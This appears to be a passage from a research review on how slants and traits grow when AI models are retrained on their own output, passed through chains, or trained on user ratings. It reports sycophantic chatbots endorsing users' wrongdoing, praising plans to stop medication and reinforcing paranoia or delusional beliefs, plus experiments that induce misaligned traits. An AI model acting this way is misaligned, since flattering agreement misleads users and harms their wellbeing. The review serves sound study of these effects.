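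The 10% remedy did not stop the slant from growing in a second experiment, in which the first model trained only on centrist articles. The centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten rounds. The human articles in this experiment were all centrist, so keeping some of them pushed the model further in that direction. The slant never exceeded the slant in the human data.

Wang and colleagues argue that the growing slant and the declining quality have different causes. Across the 66 models, the weights of 3,243 of the 9,216 neurons changed along with the slant, and the weights of 1,033 changed along with quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the 364 expected by chance. This fits the argument, but correlations can't show which neurons produce a slant.

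### A widening gender gap in biographies

The experiments in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The researchers first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. They then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had written itself.

The model wrote these biographies in one of two ways. In seeded generation, it received the first 30 tokens (words or word fragments) of a human biography and wrote the rest. The average biography had 78 tokens, so people had written more than a third of this "synthetic" text. In few-shot generation, the model received three human biographies as examples and wrote a complete new one.

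To measure the gender gap, the researchers gave the model human-written biographies it hadn't trained on and asked it to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. For each of the 28 professions, they subtracted the percentage of women's biographies it got right from the percentage of men's. They then squared the differences, averaged them and took the square root, which keeps differences in opposite directions from cancelling out and gives large ones more weight.

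The measure of general ability was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in subjects such as law and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. The table shows the results for continual training alongside those of a comparison model trained repeatedly on the human biographies.

| Round | Seeded: gender gap | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: gender gap | Few-shot: MMLU | Human text: gender gap | Human text: MMLU |
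|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 41.97 | 16.36 | 40.55 | 12.57 | 40.31 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.54 | 18.82 | 38.80 | 11.31 | 38.19 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.54 | 15.64 | 29.23 | 12.44 | 36.29 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.82 | 13.93 | 26.85 | 12.57 | 34.57 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.08 | 13.45 | 24.63 | – | – |

With seeded generation, two of the 28 professions, attorney and nurse, accounted for about two-thirds of the increase, measured in squared gaps. At the start, the model recognised male attorneys 20.5 points more often than female ones, and by round five the gap was 49 points. For nurses, the gap in favour of women grew from 9 points to 43. The wrong option was paralegal for attorneys and physician for nurses, so the model mistook female attorneys for paralegals much more often than male ones, and male nurses for physicians much more often than female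 ones.

With few-shot generation, the gender gap returned almost to its starting value, probably because the model was breaking down. By round five, its MMLU score was no better than guessing, and its accuracy at recognising professions had dropped from 80% to 72%. A model that gives the same answer for everyone has no gender gap, even if the answer is wrong. The gap for attorneys fell from 44 points in round two to 0.2 in round five, which fits this explanation. Some other gaps stayed large, including 29 points for nurses.

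Two other tests of gender bias gave conflicting results. SOFA measures how much the probability a model assigns to a stereotype changes with the gender mentioned. This score doubled under seeded generation, from 0.51 to 1.02. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in a pair of nearly identical sentences. That share rose from 57.8% to 61.3% in the first round but ended at 55.6%. A developer who checked only CrowS-Pairs might have concluded that the loop had made the model slightly fairer.

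### Whether fairness worsens before general ability

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* concludes that fairness declines before general ability does. The first-round results support this. The gender gap grew by a fifth under seeded generation, while the MMLU score barely changed. The gap also grew in the other three set-ups, where MMLU scores fell by at most 1.6 points.

The later rounds support it less clearly. Between rounds one and three of seeded generation, the gap stayed near 16 while the MMLU score fell by more than 6 points. By round three, the model had lost 39% of its original margin over guessing, while the gap had grown by only 21%. By round five, the model had lost 59% of that margin and the gap had grown by 47%. The scores also have no error margins, so it is hard to tell a trend from chance variation over so few rounds.

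The MMLU score of the model trained on human text also fell, to 34.57 in round four, almost as low as the 33.82 under seeded generation. Most of the decline therefore came from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies, regardless of who wrote them. The gender gap, however, didn't grow with human text.

The researchers also point out that perplexity improved while fairness declined. This is weak evidence that the model was otherwise working well, because they measured perplexity on the same text the model had just trained on, and it also improved with human biographies.

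Restarting from the same model each round protected general ability better than it protected fairness. After five rounds, seeded generation gave an MMLU score of 39.14 and a gender gap of 17.92, while few-shot generation gave 37.31 and 18.90. Both MMLU scores were well above those under continual training. With seeded generation, almost all of the increase in the gender gap came in round one, when it reached 17.51. The gap then fluctuated between 14 and 18 with no clear trend.

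### Seven traits that mostly failed to grow

Roe and colleagues deliberately gave models a trait and checked whether it grew. The seven traits were mystical bliss, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, sycophancy (flattering agreement), misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA stock, and "misalignment", which they produced with examples of reckless financial advice.

For each trait, the researchers first trained a model on a small set of AI-written examples. That model then answered questions about everyday problems, and its answers became the training data for the next model. Each round normally restarted from the original model. In a second setting, the models wrote free-standing documents from a neutral opening line. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each trait from 1 to 100 based on responses to 12 test questions or openings. A 15-point rise counted as amplification only if it appeared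 in round four or later.

In the document setting, only 12 of 270 runs met this standard: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment. Small changes in the amount of data could change the outcome. In the examples Roe and colleagues highlight, bliss and misalignment grew when each round used 30 documents, but held steady or faded when each round used 50.

The question-and-answer setting was just as sensitive. Superstitious optimism grew in runs that began with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 answers per round. With 26 starting examples, it dropped almost to zero by round six. Bliss held steady with 250 or 1,000 answers per round, and in some longer runs it lasted for 20 rounds without growing. This pattern suggests that chance caused much of the growth. A batch of 30 answers can easily be more extreme than the model's usual output, while a batch of 1,000 will be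 close to its average.

Roe and colleagues tested the role of chance by repeating question-and-answer runs in which a trait had grown. They kept the first trained model and changed only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in sampling and training. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats. Hopelessness grew again much more often than the other traits, in 36 of 60 repeats compared with 7 of 110.

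When the first model was also retrained, a trait grew in only one of 170 repeats. This number overstates how fragile amplification is, because many of the retrained models may have lacked the trait to begin with. For hopelessness, increasing the starting examples from 14 to 16 raised the score from just above 5 to above 40, so a slightly unlucky training run could leave almost nothing to amplify. Growth was more robust in the document setting. Changing the batch size or learning rate usually eliminated it, but it persisted in several cases.

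The 15-point standard also misses slow growth. A trait that gained 2 points per round would need eight rounds to qualify. A model that started above 85 could never qualify, because the scale ends at 100.

Models usually became less coherent as a trait grew stronger. Superstitiously optimistic models repeated lucky emojis, and hopeless ones repeated apologies or single words. Roe and colleagues call this a natural shield, since developers are unlikely to release models that write this way. Sycophancy is a worrying exception, because models that grew more sycophantic still wrote fluently on the surface while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

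### Why preference training made traits grow

Traits grew much more reliably when Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO). This method trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". It makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. For each pair, the training reduces the quantity

−log σ(β × (C − R))

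where C and R are the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers since the round began, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as C − R grows. The setting β controls how far the model moves: at a higher β, a smaller change is enough to bring the quantity close to zero.

Nobody judged which answers were better. Roe and colleagues chose them by source, to imitate users who always prefer the newest model.

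| Round | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Starting model, continual training | Starting model, restarted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examples of the trait | Original model's | Original model | Original model |
| 2 | Round 1 model's | Original model's | Round 1 model | Original model |
| 3 | Round 2 model's | Original model's | Round 2 model | Original model |

From round two onwards, the chosen answers show more of the trait than the rejected ones, so each round pushes the model towards the trait. In continual training, C and R start again from zero each round, but the model keeps the trait it has already gained, so the increases add up. If one round adds 8 points to a trait, five rounds might add 40. In restarted training, each round starts from the original model, so the trait would be about 8 points above its original level after each round.

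The experiments broadly matched this account. Under continual training, bliss and superstitious optimism grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew. This growth occurred across a wide range of settings. When training restarted each round, the traits grew only with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and that growth stopped after the second round.

Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back instead of the original model, because that earlier model still showed slightly less of the trait than the latest one. This setup is closer to what happens when a company compares a new version with a recent one.

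Roe and colleagues found no amplification when they continually trained a model on its own documents without any rejected answers, so continual training alone was not enough to cause it. In the question-and-answer setting, hopelessness grew in some runs and not in others, whether training was continual or restarted. Training a model only to imitate its predecessor does not reward it for going beyond that predecessor, as training it to differ from an older version does.

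Preference training also harmed the writing less. Coherence scores usually stayed fairly high as a trait grew, although sentences were much shorter by round four and the text expressing bliss became a series of brief consolations. A developer could therefore miss a growing trait more easily than in the other settings. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another.

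### How human text changes the direction of drift

The human text that enters a training loop can determine whether a slant grows or shrinks. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran loops of 20 generations, restarting each generation from one of four small models (1 to 1.7 billion parameters). They added the generated text to a growing pool, usually with new human text, and drew the next generation's training data from that pool.

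The political experiment used tweets by US senators, sorted into left-wing and right-wing and mixed in five proportions. Mixtures with a strong slant in either direction led to less slanted output by the end. A moderate left-wing slant grew, and a moderate right-wing slant turned into a left-wing one.

A drift towards a single point slightly left of neutral would explain all of these results. In a hypothetical example, slant is measured from −100 (left) to 100 (right), and the loop moves every starting slant halfway towards −20.

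| Slant in the human tweets | Slant after the loop | Change |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −60 | Shrinks |
| −10 | −15 | Grows |
| 10 | −5 | Switches sides |
| 100 | 40 | Shrinks |

The illustration also matches the finding that the most slanted mixtures moved furthest. Kovač and colleagues found that neutral tweets gradually replaced extreme ones, while the share of moderate tweets hardly changed. A loop like this can increase a slant only up to the level the models drift towards.

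Kovač and colleagues also ran 1,600 loops on 800 small collections of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs to see which kinds of human text best preserved quality and variety. Text tended to deteriorate more in loops using collections with a more varied vocabulary, and less in loops using collections that were higher in quality or covered more varied subjects. These findings are correlations, and they concern quality and variety rather than slant.

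When the researchers trained models on all three kinds of text at once, the properties of one kind had almost no effect on the others. Three of 72 possible effects across kinds were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, compared with 18 of 36 within the same kind. A feedback loop could therefore damage AI-written tweets while leaving AI-written encyclopedia paragraphs almost unaffected.

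A larger share of generated text usually did more harm, but the pattern varied by dataset. On one set of tweets, quality and variety barely changed when one-sixteenth of the added text was generated, and the losses stopped increasing once the share reached half. On Wikipedia paragraphs, the losses were largest at intermediate shares.

### Reconciling the experiments

| Study | Models | Text per round | First model trained on | What happened to the slant or trait |
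|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 | 1,518 articles | Human news | Grew by 14 points, then levelled off |
| *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* | 0.5 billion parameters | 27,752 biographies | Human biographies | Ended 5 to 6 points higher in three of four set-ups |
| Roe and colleagues, imitation | 1 to 70 billion parameters | Mostly dozens of answers or documents | AI-written examples | Rarely grew by 15 points |
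| Roe and colleagues, continual DPO | 4 billion parameters | 40 to 160 pairs of answers | AI-written examples | Usually grew, by an amount that depended on the trait |
| Kovač and colleagues | 1 to 1.7 billion parameters | 4,000 posts | Senators' tweets | Grew, shrank or switched sides |

The imitation results conflict less than they seem to. In the biography experiment with seeded generation and restarts, the gender gap grew by 4.3 points when the model first switched from human to generated text, and by only 0.4 points over the next four rounds. Even the starting examples in Roe and colleagues' loops were AI-written, so their loops had no such switch, and they would have called the biography loop stable if they had measured it from its first generated round.

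This doesn't explain everything, because the gap kept growing after the first round, by another 3.5 points under continual training with seeded generation and another 2.5 with few-shot generation and restarts. Neither increase would likely count as amplification under a 15-point standard, and even the 14-point rise in GPT-2's right-leaning output would narrowly miss it. The scales measure different things, so this comparison only shows how strict the standard is.

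The sampling method probably explains part of GPT-2's drift but not the growth of the gender gap in the biography model. That model sampled its words at a temperature of 0.9, which should only slightly exaggerate the differences between its learned probabilities. The cause of the growth is still unclear.

Model size could matter too, but these experiments can't isolate it, because the studies with larger models also used different traits and much less text. Size alone does not prevent a trait from growing, since hopelessness grew in some runs of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied a related loop in *Pride and Prejudice*, where models revise their own answers without retraining, and found that larger models were less biased towards their own output. None of the retraining experiments came close to the scale at which leading companies train their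 models.

Models trained on web text also learn from other models' output, and none of these loops fully reproduced that. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models that train on each other's output. They prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, the models still settle at an equilibrium if each gets enough real data in every round, though that equilibrium can be slanted.

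## Outputs passed along as the next input, without retraining

A slant can also change when nobody retrains a model. Suppose one AI system summarises a report, a second summarises the summary, and a third turns the result into a news item. The second and third systems work only from the previous system's text. Psychologists have studied such transmission chains in people since the 1930s, in experiments that resemble the game of telephone. In a chain, each step from input to output counts as one round.

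### Where a chain of learners ends up

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out what happens when people learn a language from others who learned it the same way. In this process, called iterated learning, each learner sees data from the previous learner, forms a hypothesis about the rule behind the data, and produces new data for the next. The learners all start with the same prior, the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing data, and update it by Bayes' rule.

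If each learner then samples a hypothesis according to its updated probability, the chain converges on the prior. After enough steps, a learner's chance of holding a hypothesis equals that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

For example, take two hypotheses, A and B, and a prior of 0.6 on A. Each learner gets one observation, which points to the previous learner's hypothesis 80% of the time. The first learner is certain of B, so the second sees evidence for B with a probability of 80% and evidence for A with a probability of 20%. The second learner's updated probability of A is

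after evidence for A: (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86

after evidence for B: (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.27

The chance that the second learner chooses A is therefore 0.2 × 0.86 + 0.8 × 0.27, or 0.39. If the first learner had held A, it would have been 0.74. For any later step,

next chance of A = 0.39 + 0.35 × current chance of A

| Learner | Chance of A if the first learner holds B | Chance of A if the first learner holds A |
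|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Eventually | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The distance from the prior shrinks to 35% of its previous size at each step. More reliable evidence slows the process but doesn't change where it ends. With observations that are right 95% of the time, about 80% of the distance remains after each step. Griffiths and Kalish explain that the first learner's belief enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every step.

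A chain can therefore replace the original slant with the learners' own instead of enlarging the original. The slant may grow, shrink or switch sides depending on where it starts, as with the senators' tweets in Kovač and colleagues' retraining loops. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies the theory of iterated learning to retraining on generated text.

The result assumes that learners see only their predecessor's data. If they also get fresh data from the world, the outcome depends on those data too. The amount of data also matters. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) shows that a chain can preserve what the first learner taught if each learner gets slightly more data than the one before.

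### Learners who pick the likeliest hypothesis

If learners choose the most probable hypothesis (argmax) instead of sampling, the outcome depends on whether one observation can outweigh the prior. With a prior of 0.9 on A, evidence for B lowers the probability of A only to 0.69. Every learner after the first therefore picks A, even if the first was certain of B.

With a prior of 0.6, evidence for B lowers the probability of A to 0.27, so learners always follow the evidence. The prior therefore has no influence, and the chain ends with A and B equally likely. This changes when the prior reaches 0.8, the same as the reliability of the evidence.

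A weak prior matters again if some observations fit both hypotheses equally well, because learners who see such an observation rely on the prior alone and pick A. If A has a prior probability of 0.6 and half of all observations are uninformative, Griffiths and Kalish's formula gives A a long-run chance of 86%. Label noise had a similar effect on the face classifier, which gave the more common answer when it could not classify a face reliably.

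### Language models that pass on a rule

Ren, Guo and colleagues applied this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). They argue that a model reading examples in its prompt behaves roughly like a Bayesian learner that picks the most likely hypothesis, so a chain of identical models should converge on the hypothesis with the highest prior. They present this convergence as guaranteed, but the even split under a prior of 0.6 is a counterexample.

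In the first task, a model saw examples of which objects turned on a light, guessed the rule, and wrote new examples for the next copy of itself. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B. To introduce a known bias, the researchers named one object "screen" and told the model to turn off the screen after the experiment. This instruction had nothing to do with the rule, but it made the model more likely to guess that the screen left the light off. The researchers tried six strengths of this hint, and when the examples were weak evidence, five of them led the models to become nearly certain of this guess. Stronger evidence limited the bias more.

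Ren and colleagues then had an outside program check each guessed rule against the eight original examples, so that the model could revise it. For Claude 3 Haiku, the final rules explained an average of 7.5 of the eight examples, compared with 6.4 without the check. But 90% of the final rules still contained the slanted guess, the same share as before. This share rose from 70% to 80% for one version of GPT-3.5 and from 80% to 100% for another. Checking outputs against the original data can catch only slants that conflict with the data, and the researchers had chosen examples that fitted both the slanted rule and a different one.

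In a second task, a model invented acronyms after reading examples from the previous round. Language models tend to produce common words, so the researchers tracked how many of the acronyms were common words. They also tried showing the model only acronyms that weren't.

| Common words among the 20 starting examples | Final share when the model saw the previous round's acronyms | Final share when it saw only uncommon ones |
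|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 22% |
| 20% | 94% | 25% |
| 30% | 93% | 45% |
| 40% | 98% | 34% |
| 50% | 96% | 50% |

Filtering kept the average share of common words much lower, though some averages varied widely between runs. Even when the examples contained no common words, 22% to 50% of the model's new acronyms were common words. This kind of filter therefore has to be applied at every step, because the model reintroduces its bias each time.

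### Summaries of summaries

Chains of ordinary text also drift towards a model's own habits. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had a January 2023 version of ChatGPT shorten a story, then shorten its own summary twice more. They ran five such chains in each of five experiments, using material from earlier studies in which people had passed stories along.

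ChatGPT tended to keep the same kinds of content as people had. The share of details that survived was 6 percentage points higher for those that fitted gender stereotypes than for those that didn't, and 12 points higher for negative events than for positive ones. It was 32 points higher for social information than for other information, and 52 points higher for warnings of danger in a product report than for the rest of the report.

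Most of the change came in the first summary, and the text was fairly stable after that. The experiments therefore show that one summary can introduce a slant, but the slant grew little along the chain. ChatGPT favoured stereotyped details from the start. Among the people in the earlier gender study, details that broke stereotypes survived better in the first few steps, and those that fitted stereotypes gained the advantage only later.

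Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They passed an invented 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 steps, telling the model each time to share "the important parts", and repeated the chain 100 times. On average, 8.8 of the article's 26 details survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. Names, places and the main sum of money tended to survive, while quotations, hedges and supporting figures tended to disappear. Asking the model to write a final version for a human reader restored almost none of the lost details.

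In their other experiments, texts that began with different degrees of certainty all moved towards moderate confidence. When several arguments appeared together, weaker but valid ones dropped out while strong ones remained. Emotional language became milder, especially morally charged negative emotion. ChatGPT had kept negative events better than positive ones, but the two findings may be compatible, since a summary can report a bad event in a neutral tone. The instructions and models also differed.

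Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured how strongly a chain pulls different texts towards the same point. They started with 20 human-written texts and ran each through 50 steps, five times for every combination of six models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Software scored toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each score, they fitted a straight line:

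score after 50 steps = I + s × starting score

If s is between −1 and 1, running the chain repeatedly leads to a score of I/(1 − s), called an attractor. Its strength is 1 − s, and at a strength of 1, the starting text does not affect the result. All combinations of model, instruction and score had an attractor by this definition.

Open-ended instructions produced stronger attractors. "Continue" produced the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest, probably because rephrasing ties a model more closely to the text it received. Raising one model's temperature strengthened the attractors for "rephrase" and "take inspiration" but not for "continue". Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four scores and quickly fell close to zero, so these chains reduced the toxicity of the original texts instead of amplifying it.

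The attractor's position depended on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x7B made them longer. The result of a single step did not always predict later results. When the models took inspiration from each text, Mistral 7B's first outputs were less toxic than those of Llama 3 8B, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

The straight-line method can miss some of what happens because it describes only a single attractor. With the two Llama models, the texts' positivity scores gathered around two separate values, so two texts with slightly different starting points might end up far apart.

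### Pictures and captions

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) used Stable Diffusion XL to draw a picture from a text prompt and LLaVA to describe the picture in at most 50 words, then used the description as the next prompt. They ran 700 chains of 100 rounds, one for each combination of 100 deliberately varied starting prompts and seven temperature settings for LLaVA. One chain began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious room with a red colour scheme.

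The content changed quickly at first, and the size of the changes levelled off after about 20 rounds. Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. They call the result "visual elevator music". Higher temperatures made successive descriptions differ more but led to much the same themes.

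The number 12 is only a rough measure of convergence. The sorting method, k-means, divides any collection into groups. It gave between 14 and 20 groups when the researchers applied it to each temperature separately. Some groups were also broad, such as "domestic scenes and food imagery". The recurring motifs are still hard to explain as chance, given how varied the prompts were.

The captioning model seems to matter more than the image generator. Across 16 pairings of four generators with four captioning models, the captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed per round, and the generator explained 0.2%. The instruction to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms" may also have favoured dramatic scenery. Hintze and colleagues suspect that the motifs reflect common pictures in the training data, but they did not test this by varying the data.

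Convergence can begin sooner. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that successive pictures in a similar loop were usually alike from the second round, with similarity scores above 0.75. The main experiments therefore used only one pass through the loop.

### Chains that include people

The models in these experiments passed outputs only to other models. People took part in separate chains or read the final text, so the results don't show whether a person in the middle of a model chain would correct a slant or add to it.

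Chains of only people do converge on people's own expectations. Hintze and colleagues cite an experiment in which each participant learned a mathematical relationship from the previous participant's answers. The chains tended towards a rising straight line, whatever relationship the first person saw.

Ghafouri and Ferrara had participants read either original texts or versions that had passed through 100 steps of an AI chain. Those who read the processed versions rated them as more credible and polished, but remembered facts less accurately and saw less balance between viewpoints. The loss of detail did not make readers more suspicious, so they might have passed the processed versions on without checking them.

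In *Machine culture* (2023), a perspective article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues describe culture as evolving through variation, transmission and selection, and argue that AI now affects all three. They suggest that because people and machines have different biases, a mixed society might preserve ideas that people alone would lose. But mismatched biases could also make people and machines lose more information when they pass it to each other.

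The two-hypothesis example shows how a mixed chain could shift people's answers. Suppose people with a prior of 0.4 on A take turns with a model whose prior is 0.9. Both sample their answers, and the evidence is again 80% reliable. A chain of people would settle at a 40% chance of A, and a chain of models at 90%. In the mixed chain, people choose A 55% of the time and the model chooses it 84% of the time. People's answers now lean towards A, although their prior still favours B. People also shift the model's answers towards B, but by a smaller amount, because the model's prior is stronger.

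*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) uses real human-AI chains, in which a person takes over one of four stages: planning, writing, reviewing or revising. Because each stage is a different job, the study is designed to compare ways of dividing the work. Measuring how a bias grows would require people and models to repeat the same step many times.

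## Training on users' approval

Developers train chatbots on users' ratings as well as on text, which creates a feedback loop. Users rate a chatbot's answers, the developer trains the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones, and the new answers influence what users believe and which answers they like next. The main worry is sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they want to hear by agreeing with them, flattering them or approving of their actions more than an impartial adviser would.

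In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a sample of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, point out that people favour information that supports their existing beliefs or comforts them. Their scores pass this preference on to the model.

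A weak preference can have a strong effect. Suppose users prefer the more agreeable of two replies 55% of the time. In the standard statistical model of such comparisons, the agreeable reply then earns a reward that is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Training typically maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the original model. The best solution multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by

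e^(0.20/β)

With β = 0.1, a model that gave agreeable replies half the time would give them 88% of the time after training. A 5-point slant in the ratings becomes a 38-point slant in the answers. If the developer then trains the new model the same way, the share rises to 98%, much as traits accumulated when Roe and colleagues used continual preference training. The numbers in this example are invented, and real training also rewards other qualities, such as accuracy.

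### How often chatbots side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used three sets of prompts to measure how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do.

| Prompts | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | About 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
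| 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature | Not measured | 47% |

According to the published summary, models endorsed users' actions "49% more often" than people did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, and the 87% in the table is based on that reading.

One Reddit user left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

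The Reddit result needs careful reading because the researchers chose only posts that the forum had condemned, which made the human figure zero. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have given about 50%. In the other two sets, the researchers counted only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. This excluded more than two-thirds of a typical model's replies, but other ways of counting gave the same pattern.

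The models tested are also no longer current. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report testing models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash between March and August 2025.

### What agreement does to users, and why they like it

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table shows how ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, differed between people who received approval and people who received disapproval.

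| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Neither tone nor the label made a reliable difference to people's judgements. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

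Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral group because people often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't show how much of each difference came from the approval and how much from the disapproval. In the live chat, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than most advisers would be. Nobody knows who was at fault in the live-chat conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel justified.

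Participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the approving chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. One likely reason is that approval lets people keep a good opinion of themselves without changing anything. Many also thought the approval was impartial. They described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one, and those who considered their chatbot more objective were more strongly influenced.

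These results support two links in the loop: approving answers make people surer of themselves, and people rate such answers highly. The researchers did not train a model on the ratings or check whether people came to want more approval over time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew shows how ratings can push a chatbot in public use towards agreeing with users. The company released it to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

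Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The earlier illustration shows how this could happen if the main signal scores agreeable replies 0.20 lower than others. By itself, that signal would hold the share of agreeable replies to 12%. Adding the users' preference with equal weight would bring the share back to 50%, and doubling that weight would raise it to 88%.

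Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company released the update because of those users' reactions. User approval had helped to shape the model and then helped it pass the user trial, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing that approval was the problem.

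Within two days, OpenAI decided to change course based on early use. It edited the model's standing instructions, then restored the previous version of the model, which took about another day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The company called its explanation an early assessment and published no test separating the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. The explanation also covers only how ratings affect a model and gives no evidence that the update changed users' beliefs or what they later rated highly.

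### The faster loop inside a conversation

A chatbot can reinforce a belief without retraining, because it bases each reply on the conversation so far. If a user voices a suspicion, the model may support it. The user may then state it more firmly, and the model responds to the firmer version. Each round takes seconds. Dohnány and colleagues compare the extreme case to *folie à deux*, a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce a delusion.

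A test of this idea used 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played the user, an employee whose team had not invited them to lunch, and another played the chatbot. A third copy scored the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. More paranoia in the user's message predicted more in the chatbot's next reply (coefficient 0.450), and the chatbot's paranoia also predicted the user's (0.374).

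Multiplying the coefficients gives a gain of about 0.17 for the path from user to chatbot and back, so mutual influence alone would fade quickly. For paranoia to keep growing, each side would also have to carry over much of it from its own earlier messages. The simulation can't show how people would respond, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

### Whether an ideal reasoner is safe

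Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether perfect reasoning would protect a user. Their simulated user is unsure which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe (true in the model) or dangerous (false). Each round has four steps:

1. The user states one of the claims. The more she believes a claim, the more likely she is to state it.
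2. The chatbot finds two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one at random, while a sycophantic reply picks or invents a fact that supports what the user has just said.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds on a claim by 1.5. If a user is 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous and says they are, one sycophantic reply raises her confidence to 60%. She is then more likely to repeat the claim, and a second such reply raises her confidence to 69%. When replies for the false claim outnumber those against it by 12, she is over 99% sure, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

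The simulations covered 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became convinced of the false claim and the other half of the true one. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, catastrophic spirals were reliably more common than with an impartial chatbot.

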